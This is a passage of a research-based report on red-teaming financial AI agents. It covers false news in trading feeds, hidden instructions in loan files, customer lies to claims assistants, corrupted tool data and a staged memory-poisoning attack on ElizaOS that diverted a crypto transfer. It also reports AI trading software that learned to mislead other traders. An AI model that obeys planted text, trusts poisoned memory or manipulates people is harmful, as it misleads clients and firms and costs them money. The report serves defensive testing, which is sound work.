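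The 45% rate for GPT-5 also comes from labelled text. Teams of agents did better or worse than a single agent depending on how they were organised. None of the models tested is among the strongest of late 2026. In forecasting tests by Zhang and Stadie, one false article reversed most of the forecasts that opposed it, including forecasts by Claude Sonnet 5. These results suggest that models newer than GPT-4o-mini still have the weakness, but the tests measured forecasts, not trading orders.

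Another objection is that any changed decision counts as a success, even if it doesn't help the attacker. The event experiment allows a stricter count. The decision changed in 543 of its 990 runs. In 474 runs (48% of the total), the agent took exactly the action the attacker wanted, and in another 60, bad news made it cancel a planned purchase. The other nine changes went the wrong way. The decision therefore moved at least in the attacker's direction in 54% of all runs. For stories about mood alone, barely half of the changed decisions matched the attacker's aim, so those stories disrupt the agent's decisions more than they control them.

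The sample is also effectively smaller than 3,750 runs. Repeated runs give nearly identical answers, so there are only about 375 separate combinations of stock and text, all from one trading day. Wang and Saxena therefore treat the stocks as the independent units when they calculate uncertainty. Two of their texts succeeded on all 15 stocks in every run, but this result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% across similar stocks.

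They also did not measure how the agent reacts to a harmless extra item. Their clean runs contained no added text, so some of the 62% may be a reaction to any new paragraph about the company. As in the forecasting tests, a true report of an equally serious event might have changed as many decisions.

The comparison with planted instructions depends on how one technique is classified. The "selected evidence" texts are partly prompt injection, because they contain an instruction to consider nothing else. Counting that technique with the instructions gives averages of 64% for false information and 22% for instructions, which narrows the gap from about 48 points to 42. The gap is still large, but the instructions were mostly well-known phrases not adapted to this agent, and planted instructions would have more ways to affect an agent with tools.

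The most important omission is a test with contradicting reports about the same company, which Wang and Saxena leave to future work. In a real feed, the company's denial might soon appear next to a false story about an arrest. AP took five minutes to disown the false tweet of 2013, so an agent that trades within seconds would have acted before the correction, while one that trades at the next day's opening would have read both. The 62% is therefore most relevant to agents that trade before a correction appears.

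### Why AutoRedTrader found a lower rate

In the Bitcoin simulation of *AutoRedTrader*, Liu and colleagues (not the team that attacked FinBERT) changed the agent's decision on only 16 of 60 days (26.67%) in March and April 2023. Each day, the agent searched a store of news and its own memory, then decided to buy, sell or hold. The description of the experiment does not name the language model used.

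The attack software made small edits to genuine news stories, such as changing a figure, replacing the stated cause of a price move or attributing a result to a competitor. Each edited story had to stay close in meaning to the original and get past a model that looked for misinformation. After each round, the software increased its use of the kinds of edit that had changed the agent's decisions.

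Several differences from Wang and Saxena's experiment lower the rate. Many of the edits give a trader little reason to act. If a story says that Bitcoin rose because of interest rates instead of new regulation, Bitcoin has still risen. An executive's sudden arrest is a much stronger reason to trade, but the similarity requirement rules out inventions on that scale. The genuine news also remained in the store, so the agent could read it alongside the edited stories and find some of the contradicting evidence that Wang and Saxena's agent never saw. The lowest rate in their event experiment, 26% for stories about market mood, is almost the same as the rate for these subtle edits. That may be a coincidence, but it is consistent with weaker claims having less effect on the agent.

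The share of retrieved news that was false explains less of the difference, since most of what the Bitcoin agent retrieved was false. A general method for generating fake news supplied 73% of the retrieved items, compared with 69% for AutoRedTrader, but changed only 15% of decisions.

This attacker had an advantage over someone who can only post, because the software also altered the agent's own instructions, for example to make it overconfident or more afraid of losses. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) distinguishes an adversary who plants content on the web from one who tampers with the prompt of an agent inside the system. When Liu and colleagues left the instructions alone, the attack succeeded on 14 of 60 days (23.33%), which is the fairer figure for an outsider.

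The test covered only 60 days, so small differences mean little. AutoRedTrader changed 16 decisions, and the next-best attack method changed 13. Giving the agent a summary of recent price history reduced AutoRedTrader's number to 11, which is encouraging but could be partly chance. The agent also remembered earlier days, so one changed decision could lead to others. Liu and colleagues do not report how often decisions differed between two clean runs.

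Profit was again a poor indicator of manipulation. The agent returned 23.5% without an attack and 22.3% under AutoRedTrader. Under the three other attack methods it returned between 39.9% and 52.7%.

### A test for the fund's own agent

The example fund can measure its order agent's response on a copy with no connection to the broker. Each test case should be one stock on one day, because repeating the same input adds little information. A reasonable start would be 100 cases from different months, with planned purchases, holds and sales in roughly the same proportions as in the agent's records. If the false story changed 62 of the 100 decisions, the 95% confidence interval for the share changed would be about 52% to 71%, provided the cases were independent. Cases from the same day or the same industry are not fully independent, so the tester should spread the cases across days and industries.

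Each case needs several versions of the news, all unlabelled and in the format of the live feed:

| News that the agent reads | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The genuine feed, run twice | How often decisions change by chance |
| The feed and a trivial item about the company | The effect of any added text |
| The feed and a false report of a serious event | The effect of the attack |
| The same false report and a denial from the company | Whether the agent uses contradicting evidence |
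| The feed and a true report of a similar event, from a day when one occurred | Whether the agent still responds to real news |

For every run, the tester records the action, the number of shares and whether the change went in the attacker's direction. The dollar amount also matters, because a count of changed decisions treats a change from 100 shares to 90 the same as a new order at the $1 million limit. Yan and colleagues also record the agent's reasoning and tool calls in clean and attacked runs, so a tester can find the step where they diverge. If the fund's agent reads the denial and sells anyway, the problem is in how it weighs evidence. If the denial never reaches its context, the problem is in the search or the feed, which a better model would not fix.

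## Testing submitted documents, connected tools and stored memory

The false reports in the earlier tests came from strangers who had to get them into a search index or a news feed. Lenders, insurers and compliance teams, by contrast, request text from people with a stake in the decision. A loan applicant describes the business, a claimant describes the accident, a bank customer explains where a deposit came from, and a listed company writes the annual report that analysts use to judge it. Nearly all of this text reaches the system, so the tester can concentrate on what the system does with it.

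### From a loan file to a decision

Suppose Brackwater Foods applies for a loan from a bank that lends only to companies with debts of at most 3.5 times their annual earnings. A language model copies the main figures from Brackwater's documents into a form, ordinary code calculates the ratio, and the model then writes a memo for the credit officer. Brackwater earns $4 million a year and owes $16 million. The debt includes a $4 million loan from its founder, which appears only in a note to the accounts.

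- With the founder's loan on the form: 16 ÷ 4 = 4.0, so the bank refuses.
- With the founder's loan missing: 12 ÷ 4 = 3.0, so the bank lends.

The documents could contain an instruction for AI tools to count only bank debt, which would be indirect prompt injection. Selective wording could have the same effect without any instruction, for example if the note calls the money "founder support" and never "debt". The accounts could also leave the loan out. In each case the code calculates correctly but the resulting number is wrong, and the memo may still discuss it sensibly.

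The tester therefore has to compare the form with the documents field by field. The tester can then rerun the file without the instruction, or with the note in plain words, to see whether either one caused the omission. Finding a debt that the documents never mention requires outside evidence, such as a credit register.

There is little published evidence on planted instructions in loan files, and the closest measurement comes from industry. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) placed instructions in documents for tasks such as procurement, customs classification and quality inspection, and 1,953 of 3,000 attacks (65.1%) succeeded. Attacks that tried to falsify the output succeeded most often, at rates from 74% to 97% depending on the task. Like a borrower submitting accounts, a supplier submitting a specification gains from a favourable reading. The 65% success rate is a good reason for banks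 to run this kind of test on loan files, but it is a poor forecast of the result because banks use different forms, rules and checks.

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) studied applicants who alter their details to get a loan, using data from the lending platform Lending Club. Training on altered applications made its three models (a logistic regression, a simple neural network and a transformer) much more robust when the test used the same kind of alteration. The models took tables of data as input, not letters or accounts, so the results don't show how a language model would treat an applicant's explanatory letter.

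### FinVault

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinVault*, built 31 simulated workflows in lending, insurance, securities, payments, risk management and compliance, which includes checks for money laundering. Each workflow has a database that the agent can change, along with permission checks and logs. An attack succeeds only if the agent does something the rules forbid, such as approving a fraudulent application, so these rates do not count every changed decision. Yang and colleagues defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory cases and tried eight attack techniques on each, which makes 856 attacks. They tested ten models, including these six:

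| Model | Credit | Insurance | Compliance and money laundering | All workflows | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 41.3% | 65.2% | 52.1% | 50.0% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 26.1% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 37.6% | 71% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 12.0% | 36.6% | 34.9% | 27.1% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.2% | 26.8% | 28.1% | 23.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 14.1% | 7.4% | 21% |
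| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.7% | 4.5% | 11.5% | 6.7% | 26% |

The last column matters most for a firm whose customers can try again. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 93% of the attacks, but at least one of the eight techniques succeeded against about a quarter of the weaknesses. Asking the agent to play a role was among the most effective techniques, succeeding 64.5% of the time against Qwen3-Max but only 5.6% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. The Claude models often asked for clarification of ambiguous requests that other models carried out.

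Yang and colleagues conclude that insurance is the most vulnerable area because it leaves more to judgement, and that credit is safer because its rules are explicit. Their figures support this only weakly. Insurance had the highest rate for three of the ten models, while compliance had the highest rate for four, including the three most resistant. The benchmark's seven "credit" workflows also include reviewing insurance claims and analysing suspicious transactions. The published credit rates are consistent with being calculated over all 184 attacks in those workflows, so they cover much more than lending and don't show that lending itself is safer.

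The benchmark also provides little evidence about hidden instructions in documents. *FinHarness* (2026), which uses part of FinVault to test a defence, lists document fabrication as one of four families of attack, but FinVault's formal definition treats every attack as a user's request. It therefore measures how an agent responds when a customer lies to it or tries to persuade it. That is a realistic risk for a claims assistant, but it is different from the risk of an instruction buried on page 40 of a file.

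### A claim that the evidence exists

More than half of the FinVault attacks that relied on emotion succeeded against Qwen3-Max, but an emotional message can also contain false facts. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated emotion from false facts in *The Follow-Up Effect*. They wrote 130 requests to insurers, retailers, banks and universities that clearly must be denied under written rules because one required piece of evidence is missing. The reviewing model saw a verified fact sheet and a customer note labelled as unverified.

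In tests of four model families (Claude Haiku 5.5, Seed-2.0-Mini, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), appeals, arguments and insults without new facts raised the rate of wrong approvals by at most 3.1 percentage points. An unverified statement that supplied the missing fact raised it by 5.7 to 22.1 points when the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

The timing of the statement also mattered. In one case, a customer claimed for a broken food mixer and some plates without proof of ownership, and Claude Haiku 5.5 refused the claim. The customer replied that a receipt was attached, although nothing was, and the model approved the claim because the customer had "supplied a store receipt". When the same words came as a note with a fresh copy of the claim, the model refused it again because an unverified mention of a receipt was not enough.

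Yao and colleagues found that a false claim sent after a refusal won approval 14 to 49 percentage points more often than the same claim in a fresh request, across all seven combinations of model and reasoning mode they compared. To test whether the refusal caused this gap, they replaced it with "Noted." The gap remained in six of the seven combinations, though only four showed it clearly when they repeated the test. It disappeared in all but one when they added a line saying that someone had rechecked the records and found no change. The models may therefore have treated the later message as an update to the file.

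A newer and stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, approved none of the 130 requests in any condition it was tested in. However, it had an advantage, because the same model had helped to select the cases by confirming that each one deserved a refusal. Reasoning did not reliably protect the smaller models. Seed-2.0-Mini approved 42.1% of requests that carried a forged approval from a supervisor when it reasoned first, and 3.6% when it did not.

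These tests did not include forged receipts, so they measure whether a model treats a mention of evidence as evidence. A firm should test for this mistake and for acceptance of forged receipts separately, and should send each false claim both with the original application and in reply to a refusal.

A firm also needs to know how often the system errs on honest files. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models on 3,780 car, property and health insurance cases built from real claim materials. The models were worst at judging what had happened and what had caused it, with accuracy between 70.2% and 75.6%. In Yao and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash without reasoning approved 14.4% of the requests it should have denied, even when the customer's note contained nothing of substance. A tester who counted those approvals as successful attacks would wrongly attribute the model's own mistakes to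 the customer.

### Filings for machine readers

Listed companies knew that software was reading their reports well before language models began to do so. Automated downloads of annual and quarterly filings in the US rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

*How to Talk When a Machine is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) found that companies which expect software to download their filings often make those filings easier for software to process. These companies also avoid words that algorithms count as negative more than they avoid words listed as negative only in dictionaries for human readers. A company that simply had good news would use fewer of both, so the study is strong evidence that companies adapt to the software that evaluates their filings. However, that software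 mostly counted words. A language model can recognise bad news in neutral vocabulary, so avoiding a list of words may not work as well now.

Companies can also change the order of the sections in a filing. *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that some companies, which it does not name, draft filings so that AI models will miss or play down unwelcome information. Bradford Levy, a professor at the University of Chicago, sets a similar exercise in which students reorder the sections of an annual report, without rewriting them, to get a more favorable assessment from a model. This can work because some models make less use of information in the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias this creates.

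The article gives no success rate, but a tester can easily repeat the exercise by shuffling the sections of 50 real filings several times each and counting how often the assistant's verdict changes. Every sentence in a shuffled filing is still true, so fact-checking would not expose the manipulation.

A stated opinion can also influence a model. *Fin-Bias* (2026) took stock analysts' reports, which open with a rating, and either deleted the opening sentence or replaced the rating with a fake one. In one published example, a Llama 3 model followed the analyst's rating when the report included it and gave a different rating when it was removed. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but firms could test for it by removing the ratings from a few reports and checking whether the assistant still reaches the same view from the evidence.

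### TradeTrap

A trading agent can also receive false information through the tools and records it uses to track the market and its own account. In TradeTrap, Yan and colleagues attacked these one at a time. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks at historical prices from one October, without fees. One agent chose its own tools and next steps, while the other analysed each stock, built a portfolio and placed orders in a fixed sequence. The paper's main text does not name the language models the agents used.

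The table gives each agent's return for the month, followed by its maximum drawdown, the largest fall in the account's value from a peak.

| Test | Free-choosing agent | Fixed-sequence agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.81%, drawdown 2.33% | 0.91%, drawdown 1.59% |
| Genuine news added | 11.59%, drawdown 4.67% | Not reported |
| Fake news | 5.26%, drawdown 4.92% | 5.83%, drawdown 0.99% |
| Altered prompts | 0.89%, drawdown 8.12% | 0.57%, drawdown 1.83% |
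| False position records | 1.88%, drawdown 3.41% | −0.17%, drawdown 1.74% |
| False account feedback | 9.83%, drawdown 3.12% | −61.02%, drawdown 91.97% |

The fixed-sequence agent's clean return varied slightly between tests and was 0.99% in the one on position records.

Fake news led the free-choosing agent to make large bets, and at one point it had 77% of its capital in a single stock. The fixed-sequence agent, which scored every stock before building a portfolio, kept most of its money in cash and had 19% in its largest holding. If the largest holding fell by 10%, the first agent would lose 7.7% of its capital and the second 1.9%. The fixed sequence limited how much money the agent invested because of any one false story, although the agent still treated the stories as true.

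It is unclear how much the fake news changed the second agent's decisions. Yan and colleagues describe its 5.83% return as close to normal, but its clean return in the other tests was about 1%. They also report no run in which this agent read genuine news, so readers cannot separate the effect of false news from the effect of news in general. The low concentration is better evidence than the return.

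An insider's changes to the prompts had a larger effect on the free-choosing agent. Its trades rose from 47 to 391, and at one point it had almost all its capital in one stock. The same attack hardly changed how often the fixed-sequence agent traded. False entries in the position file reduced both agents' returns but caused no dramatic loss.

False account feedback produced the most extreme results. The attack changed what each agent read about its holdings, while a separate log kept the true record. The free-choosing agent always saw zero shares of one stock, so it kept buying. Because the market rose that month, the error increased its return. The fixed-sequence agent always saw shares it could sell, so it kept selling. The test allowed short selling, so this agent built up a huge short position in a rising stock and ended with less than $2,000. A comparison with the true log would have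 exposed both errors after the first trade.

Yan and colleagues describe how a trading agent responded to a compromised MCP data server over three days. On 22 October the server reported that Microsoft had fallen to $200 and Apple to $100, and the agent spent 78% of its cash on five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the server reported Microsoft at $520.54 and Apple at $258.45, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent mistakenly treated the Apple shares as still in its portfolio and made no trades.

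This case also shows a danger in orders for a fixed number of shares. At the false prices the purchase cost $1,900, but at the next day's prices it would have cost about $4,929. At prices near the higher level, a real broker would either have filled the order, and the agent would have spent far more than it intended, or rejected it for lack of funds.

The experiment covers one month and gives a single figure for each condition, so small differences in return may be due to chance. The huge loss from false feedback is easier to believe because it has a clear mechanism. A firm can run the same test by recording a day of genuine tool responses, then replaying them to a disconnected copy of its agent and altering one field at a time. At each step, the tester compares the holdings the agent describes with the true record.

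### Advice from a corrupted tool

False tool data can make advice unsuitable for a client without making it look worse. *Sell Me This Stock*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, replayed 23-turn financial-advice conversations to each of eight language models twice, once with clean tool data and once with manipulated data. With manipulated data, 65% to 99% of turns included a recommendation riskier than the client had asked for, but the usual quality score hardly changed.

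That score, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), rates a ranked list by how relevant each item is and how near the top it appears:

DCG = Σ relevance of item i / log₂(i + 1)

NDCG = DCG / the highest DCG that any order of the items could achieve

A list of three stocks with relevance 3, 2 and 1 has a DCG of 3 + 1.26 + 0.5 = 4.76. If the system replaces the second stock, a cautious choice, with a speculative one whose relevance is also 2, the score is still 4.76 because the formula doesn't include the client's tolerance for risk.

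*AgentDrift* (Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the study, describes tests of seven models. Ten clients each asked for advice 23 times, and the agent chose three to five stocks from a list of ten. The tools returned biased headlines and risk scores altered to make speculative stocks look safe.

| Model | Quality score, clean data | Quality score, manipulated data | Turns with an unsuitable stock, manipulated data |
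|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.654 | 0.632 | 65% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.656 | 0.673 | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.692 | 0.700 | 80% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.651 | 0.707 | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 88% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.691 | 0.722 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.744 | 0.723 | 93% |

The quality score rose under attack for four of the seven models. When Wu and colleagues added a penalty for unsuitable stocks, the score fell for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.467 to 0.290.

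The percentages in the last column overstate the attack's damage, because between 46% and 78% of turns already included an unsuitable stock when the data was clean. A turn counted if it included even one such stock, and the agents had only ten stocks to choose from. If three of the ten were too risky for a client, a random list of four would include at least one of them 83% of the time. Some clients had also taken more risk in their past choices than their stated preferences suggested. The attack did add some harm, as shown by a measure that also counts how far each stock exceeds the client's limit, which rose for all seven models.

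The models' uncritical reliance on their tools is more worrying. Across 1,840 manipulated turns in the later version, no model flagged a problem with the data, and 80% of the risk scores they cited repeated the false value exactly. Models with better general abilities tended to follow the tools more closely. Asking a model to check its own answer did not help, because it checked against the same false data. In another test, a frontier model compared the data with its own knowledge and flagged the manipulation in at least 99% of turns, yet its recommendations were no more suitable. A warning in the output does not mean that the decision has changed, as with the forecasters that detected contradictions but did not hedge.

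Biased headlines alone may have had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6's recommendations beyond ordinary variation. Wu and colleagues report that these headlines, presented with correct numbers, shifted the recommendations by 0.176 on their scale of drift. But when they repeated clean sessions, the recommendations of the models they reached over the internet, including Claude, varied by 0.174 to 0.230. The full attack caused a drift of 0.384, which is clearly larger than this variation.

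Memory played a small part in these sessions. Manipulating only the current data produced 95% of the unsuitable turns, although many of those would have been unsuitable with clean data too. Each client had a separate memory that nobody else could write to. Memory becomes a more useful target when an agent serves many people and keeps one shared memory for all of them.

### False memories in ElizaOS

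In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan, Sheng and colleagues studied memory poisoning in ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that hold and trade cryptocurrency. An ElizaOS agent can talk to people on several platforms, such as Discord and X, and stores all its conversations in one database. Before the agent acts, the software loads past exchanges from that database into the model's context.

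The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, first tried an ordinary prompt injection. They posted a reply on X that asked the agent to send them some cryptocurrency, and it did, first on a test network and then with real money on Ethereum. Marking outside text as data and telling the model not to follow it stopped this attack. It did not stop the next one, which worked in stages:

1. The attacker sent the agent a long message on Discord. It contained an invented record of earlier exchanges, in the agent's own format, and ended with a harmless question about flowers.
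2. The agent answered the question and ignored the rest.
3. The software saved the whole message in the shared database.
4. Another user, on X, asked the agent to make a transfer.
5. The software loaded the invented record, the model treated it as its own past behaviour, and the money went to the attacker's address.

The user on X had done nothing unusual, and the attacker no longer needed to be present. A log of the Discord conversation would have shown a polite answer about flowers. The transfer took place on a test network.

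Patlan and colleagues then built CrAIBench, a benchmark with 135 multi-step cryptocurrency tasks and 564 attacks. They gave four models the same core instructions either through a tool result or as a retrieved memory. Against Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four, attacks through tool results almost never succeeded, but those through memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 also followed false memories more often than tool results. All four models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence of how a current agent would behave.

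Newer work suggests that a stored memory may cause harm even if it contains no instruction. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary-looking personal details stored in memory led agents to choose worse settings when they called a tool. In finance, a note that a client hates waiting might lead an agent to accept a worse price for a faster trade. The paper presents its method as a worst-case stress test that should not be used to estimate how often the problem occurs in practice.

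CrAIBench placed the false memory directly in the context, so its 55.1% covers only the last step of an attack. For a whole system,

chance of a changed action in one later session = s × l × c

where s is the chance that the system stores the false entry, l is the chance that a later session loads it, and c is the chance that the action then changes. ElizaOS stored everything and regularly loaded its history, so s and l were high. Suppose another system stores half of such entries and loads a stored one in a fifth of relevant sessions. With c at 55%, the chance is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.55 = 5.5%.

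A stored entry can affect many sessions, however. Over 30 such sessions, if they are independent, the chance of at least one changed action is 0.5 × (1 − 0.89³⁰) ≈ 48%. A test that ends after one session would miss most of the risk. The tester should plant the entry through an account with an ordinary user's rights, close the session, and then run a series of normal requests from a different account. The system's records should show separately whether the entry was stored, whether it was loaded and whether the action changed.

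### Losses outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that attacks on financial agents' tools or memory have caused large losses. The real Ethereum transfer was the researchers' own demonstration. Patlan and colleagues also cite a case in which attackers edited agents' character files, which contain the agents' standing instructions, to make them promote tokens designed to cheat buyers. The attackers needed access to the files, so the case resembles an insider changing a prompt more than it resembles memory poisoning. Patlan and colleagues do not report how much anyone lost.

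The best-known recent loss was apparently an error. On 22 February 2026 a trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X but sent everything it held, about $250,000 by its own account. An OpenAI employee had built it days earlier, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Y100 FM's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). The stranger benefited, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone tricked the bot. The loss should therefore count as evidence about reliability rather than as a successful attack, although a cap on transfers would have reduced it in either case.

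For a private investor, the difference may not affect who bears the loss. The article, by the comparison site Finder, found that the terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull all leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood says it does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. US investor protection covers assets that go missing when a broker fails, but not trades the customer never intended.

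Whoever has to prevent the next loss needs to know whether the last one came from an attack or a mistake. The transfer record alone isn't enough to determine this, so an investigator needs the full context that the model read, including tool results and loaded memories. In the ElizaOS attack, the payment record would show only that a user asked for a transfer and that the agent sent it to the wrong address, which could easily pass for a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's.

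## Estimating the loss to a firm and to the market

To decide how much a control is worth, a firm has to estimate how much money each changed decision puts at risk. For a system that retrieves news, the estimate can start from the end-to-end formula for reversals. With exposure e, reversal r and floor f, the share of opposed forecasts that reverse because of the attack is e × (r − f). If Q is the size of the resulting order and d is the share of its value lost when the price moves the wrong way, then

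expected loss per attempt = e × (r − f) × Q × d

Zhang and Stadie's figures for the search with a reranker were 15%, 76% and 20%, so reading the article raises the reversal rate by 56 points. Suppose that every reversed forecast in the example fund leads to an order at the $1 million limit, and that the price then moves 5% against the fund:

0.15 × 0.56 × $1,000,000 × 0.05 = $4,200

This is the loss when the clean forecast pointed against the direction the attacker wanted. If that is true of half the questions, the average loss over all questions is $2,100. The order size and the price move are assumptions, since the forecasting tests placed no orders. The formula also counts only the loss on the order itself. A fund that buys $1 million of a share instead of selling $1 million is $100,000 worse off after a 5% fall, twice the $50,000 that the formula counts.

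| Change to the example | Expected loss | Loss if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4,200 | $50,000 |
| Exposure of 7%, the lowest in any period tested | $1,960 | $50,000 |
| Exposure of 29%, the highest in any period tested | $8,120 | $50,000 |
| Exposure of 59%, from four differently framed articles | $16,520 | $50,000 |
| Order limit of $250,000 | $1,050 | $12,500 |
| Twenty attempts | $84,000 in total | $1 million if all succeed |

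The figure for four articles is probably too high. Using the 42% reversal rate observed in those runs gives about $11,000.

### Why the average misleads

The $4,200 loss per attempt is an average. About 92% of attempts add no loss, and the other 8% cost $50,000 each. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one loss in twenty would be 83%. But a wording that works once on a model tends to keep working, so the fund might lose nothing or lose many times in a row. The attacker can also wait for a quiet news period, when exposure is higher, and choose the shares on which the agent seems easiest to manipulate.

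The fund's largest possible loss also depends on its daily order limit, which the formula leaves out. Without a limit, a run of false stories could turn over the whole portfolio, and a 5% move against all fifty orders would cost $2.5 million. A limit of three such orders a day would reduce that to $150,000, though the model would be just as easy to fool.

The loss can also exceed 5%. Someone who sold $1 million of Emulex shares at the bottom of the 2000 hoax would have given up stock worth about $2.5 million at that day's close. A dollar limit allows more shares to be sold once the price has collapsed, so the fund should also limit the number of shares. The average loss is useful for comparing two controls, but the fund should base its limits on the largest loss it could bear.

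### What two months of false news did to one account

In the backtest from *Fake News, Real Crashes*, a single false report had little effect on the final balance, although each report of good news led the GPT-4o-mini agent to use about $16,000 of its $20,000 buying power. Wang and Saxena also kept the false reports coming throughout the two-month test, and compared the final value of each account with its value without an attack:

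| Stock | Repeated good news | Repeated bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | −$698 | +$45 |
| Microsoft | +$503 | $0 |
| Alphabet | +$668 | −$783 |
| Meta | +$823 | +$353 |
| Micron | +$4,904 | −$799 |
| Devon Energy | +$1,654 | −$670 |
| Average | +$1,309 | −$309 |

False good news increased the value of five of the six accounts because it led the agent to buy shares that happened to rise. Much of the gain came from Micron, and the average for the other five is $590. False bad news kept the agent from buying some of the same rising shares. In a falling market, the effects would probably have been reversed.

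The account's owner still took on more risk. Under repeated good news, the account's largest fall from a peak was 7.9 percentage points deeper on average and 16.7 points deeper for Microsoft.

The two columns can't isolate the effect of good news versus bad, because the good news was invented agreement between sources and the bad news was an invented arrest. The backtest also covers only one short period, and the agent's orders cannot move historical prices. The $16,000 mostly reflects how much money the owner gave the agent, which would have placed larger orders with a larger account.

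### Who could profit

Wang and Saxena estimate that writing and posting a false story costs less than a cent. To profit from it, someone also has to trade, for example by buying shares first and selling them to the agents that the story attracts. This takes capital, a brokerage account and fast execution, none of which the attacker they model has.

The profit depends on how far the agents' orders move the price. Economists call the price change per unit of net buying or selling Kyle's lambda. Wang and Saxena use a value of about 10⁻⁷ for a thinly traded share. If this means a proportional change per dollar, one agent's order moves the price by

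$16,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.16%

On average, the agent pays about half of that, or $13, which is within their estimate of $5 to $20 per attack. Someone who held $100,000 of the share beforehand would gain about $160. But buying that much would have moved the price by about 1%, so attacking one small account this way would probably lose money.

A hundred such agents trading within the same few seconds would place $1.6 million of orders and move the price by 16%. They would overpay by about $128,000 in total, whereas multiplying Wang and Saxena's rough figure of $10 per agent by 100 gives $1,000. For very large orders, price impact usually grows more slowly than this linear formula implies, so $128,000 is probably too high, but the potential profit still grows faster than the number of agents. Wang and Saxena did not measure how many agents would make an attack worthwhile.

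Trading software might learn to manipulate other traders without anyone suggesting it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes a simulation in which trading software controlled a language model that posted on a social feed. Through trial and error, the software learned to mislead a trader that followed sentiment, which raised the software's profit by about 50%.

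Options need a different calculation, because a limit on the size of an order may not limit the loss. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells a put, which obliges it to buy a share at $100 if the holder wishes. It also buys a put that lets it sell at $95, and collects $1 per share overall. On a contract for 100 shares, the most it can lose is

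($100 − $95 − $1) × 100 = $400

If a misleading article persuades the agent that the second put is a waste of money, the possible loss rises to about $9,900. The agent's view of the share hasn't changed, so a test that counts reversed decisions would not detect the attack. For options, the firm should replace Q × d with the largest loss on the whole position.

### Why many agents may make the same mistake

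Supervisors worry that agents will make the same mistake at the same time, since many use the same news feeds and a small number of models. If their mistakes were unrelated, some agents' wrong purchases would often offset others' wrong sales.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's trading into a part that moves the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ between agents, then the variance of their average over N agents is

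(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as more agents join, but the second stays the same. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 market scenarios and found a variance of about 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, however many models are combined. The correlation is therefore about 0.48, so even in a very large group of such models, errors would cancel out no better than they would between about two independent traders.

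Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from different vendors does not necessarily make a market safer. But the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent comparisons would.

Agents that act alike can make prices more accurate. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to true value as agents replaced random traders, provided the agents had accurate information. They then gave every agent eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test combined false information with planted instructions. With only agents trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The agents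 used Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Language-model agents that ignore one another can still sell at the same moment because they have read the same headline. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* reports that in experiments at the Federal Reserve, agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. Herding there meant copying other traders, so the result does not rule out this kind of simultaneous selling. The survey found no study that applies the standard measures of herding to agents trading in live markets.

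### Three models and a fake headline

To test the effect of a shared headline, Wang and Saxena first measured how three models trade, then put hundreds of simulated agents with those trading patterns into one market.

The models gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash each held 300 shares and received recent prices, sometimes with an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was of all 300 shares.

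They also replayed the Emulex release and the three later hoaxes. The table shows how often each model sold:

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, 2013 | Almost always held | 99% | 96% |
| Pentagon explosion, 2023 | Almost always held | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna's usual reason for holding was that the report needed confirmation, so models can differ in a way that matters. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the AP tweet named Barack Obama, and many of its replies that didn't sell identified the tweet as the hoax. When the tweet said "the President" instead, it sold in 96%. Its caution apparently came from memory of the old story, which would not help with a new one.

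### The simulated crash

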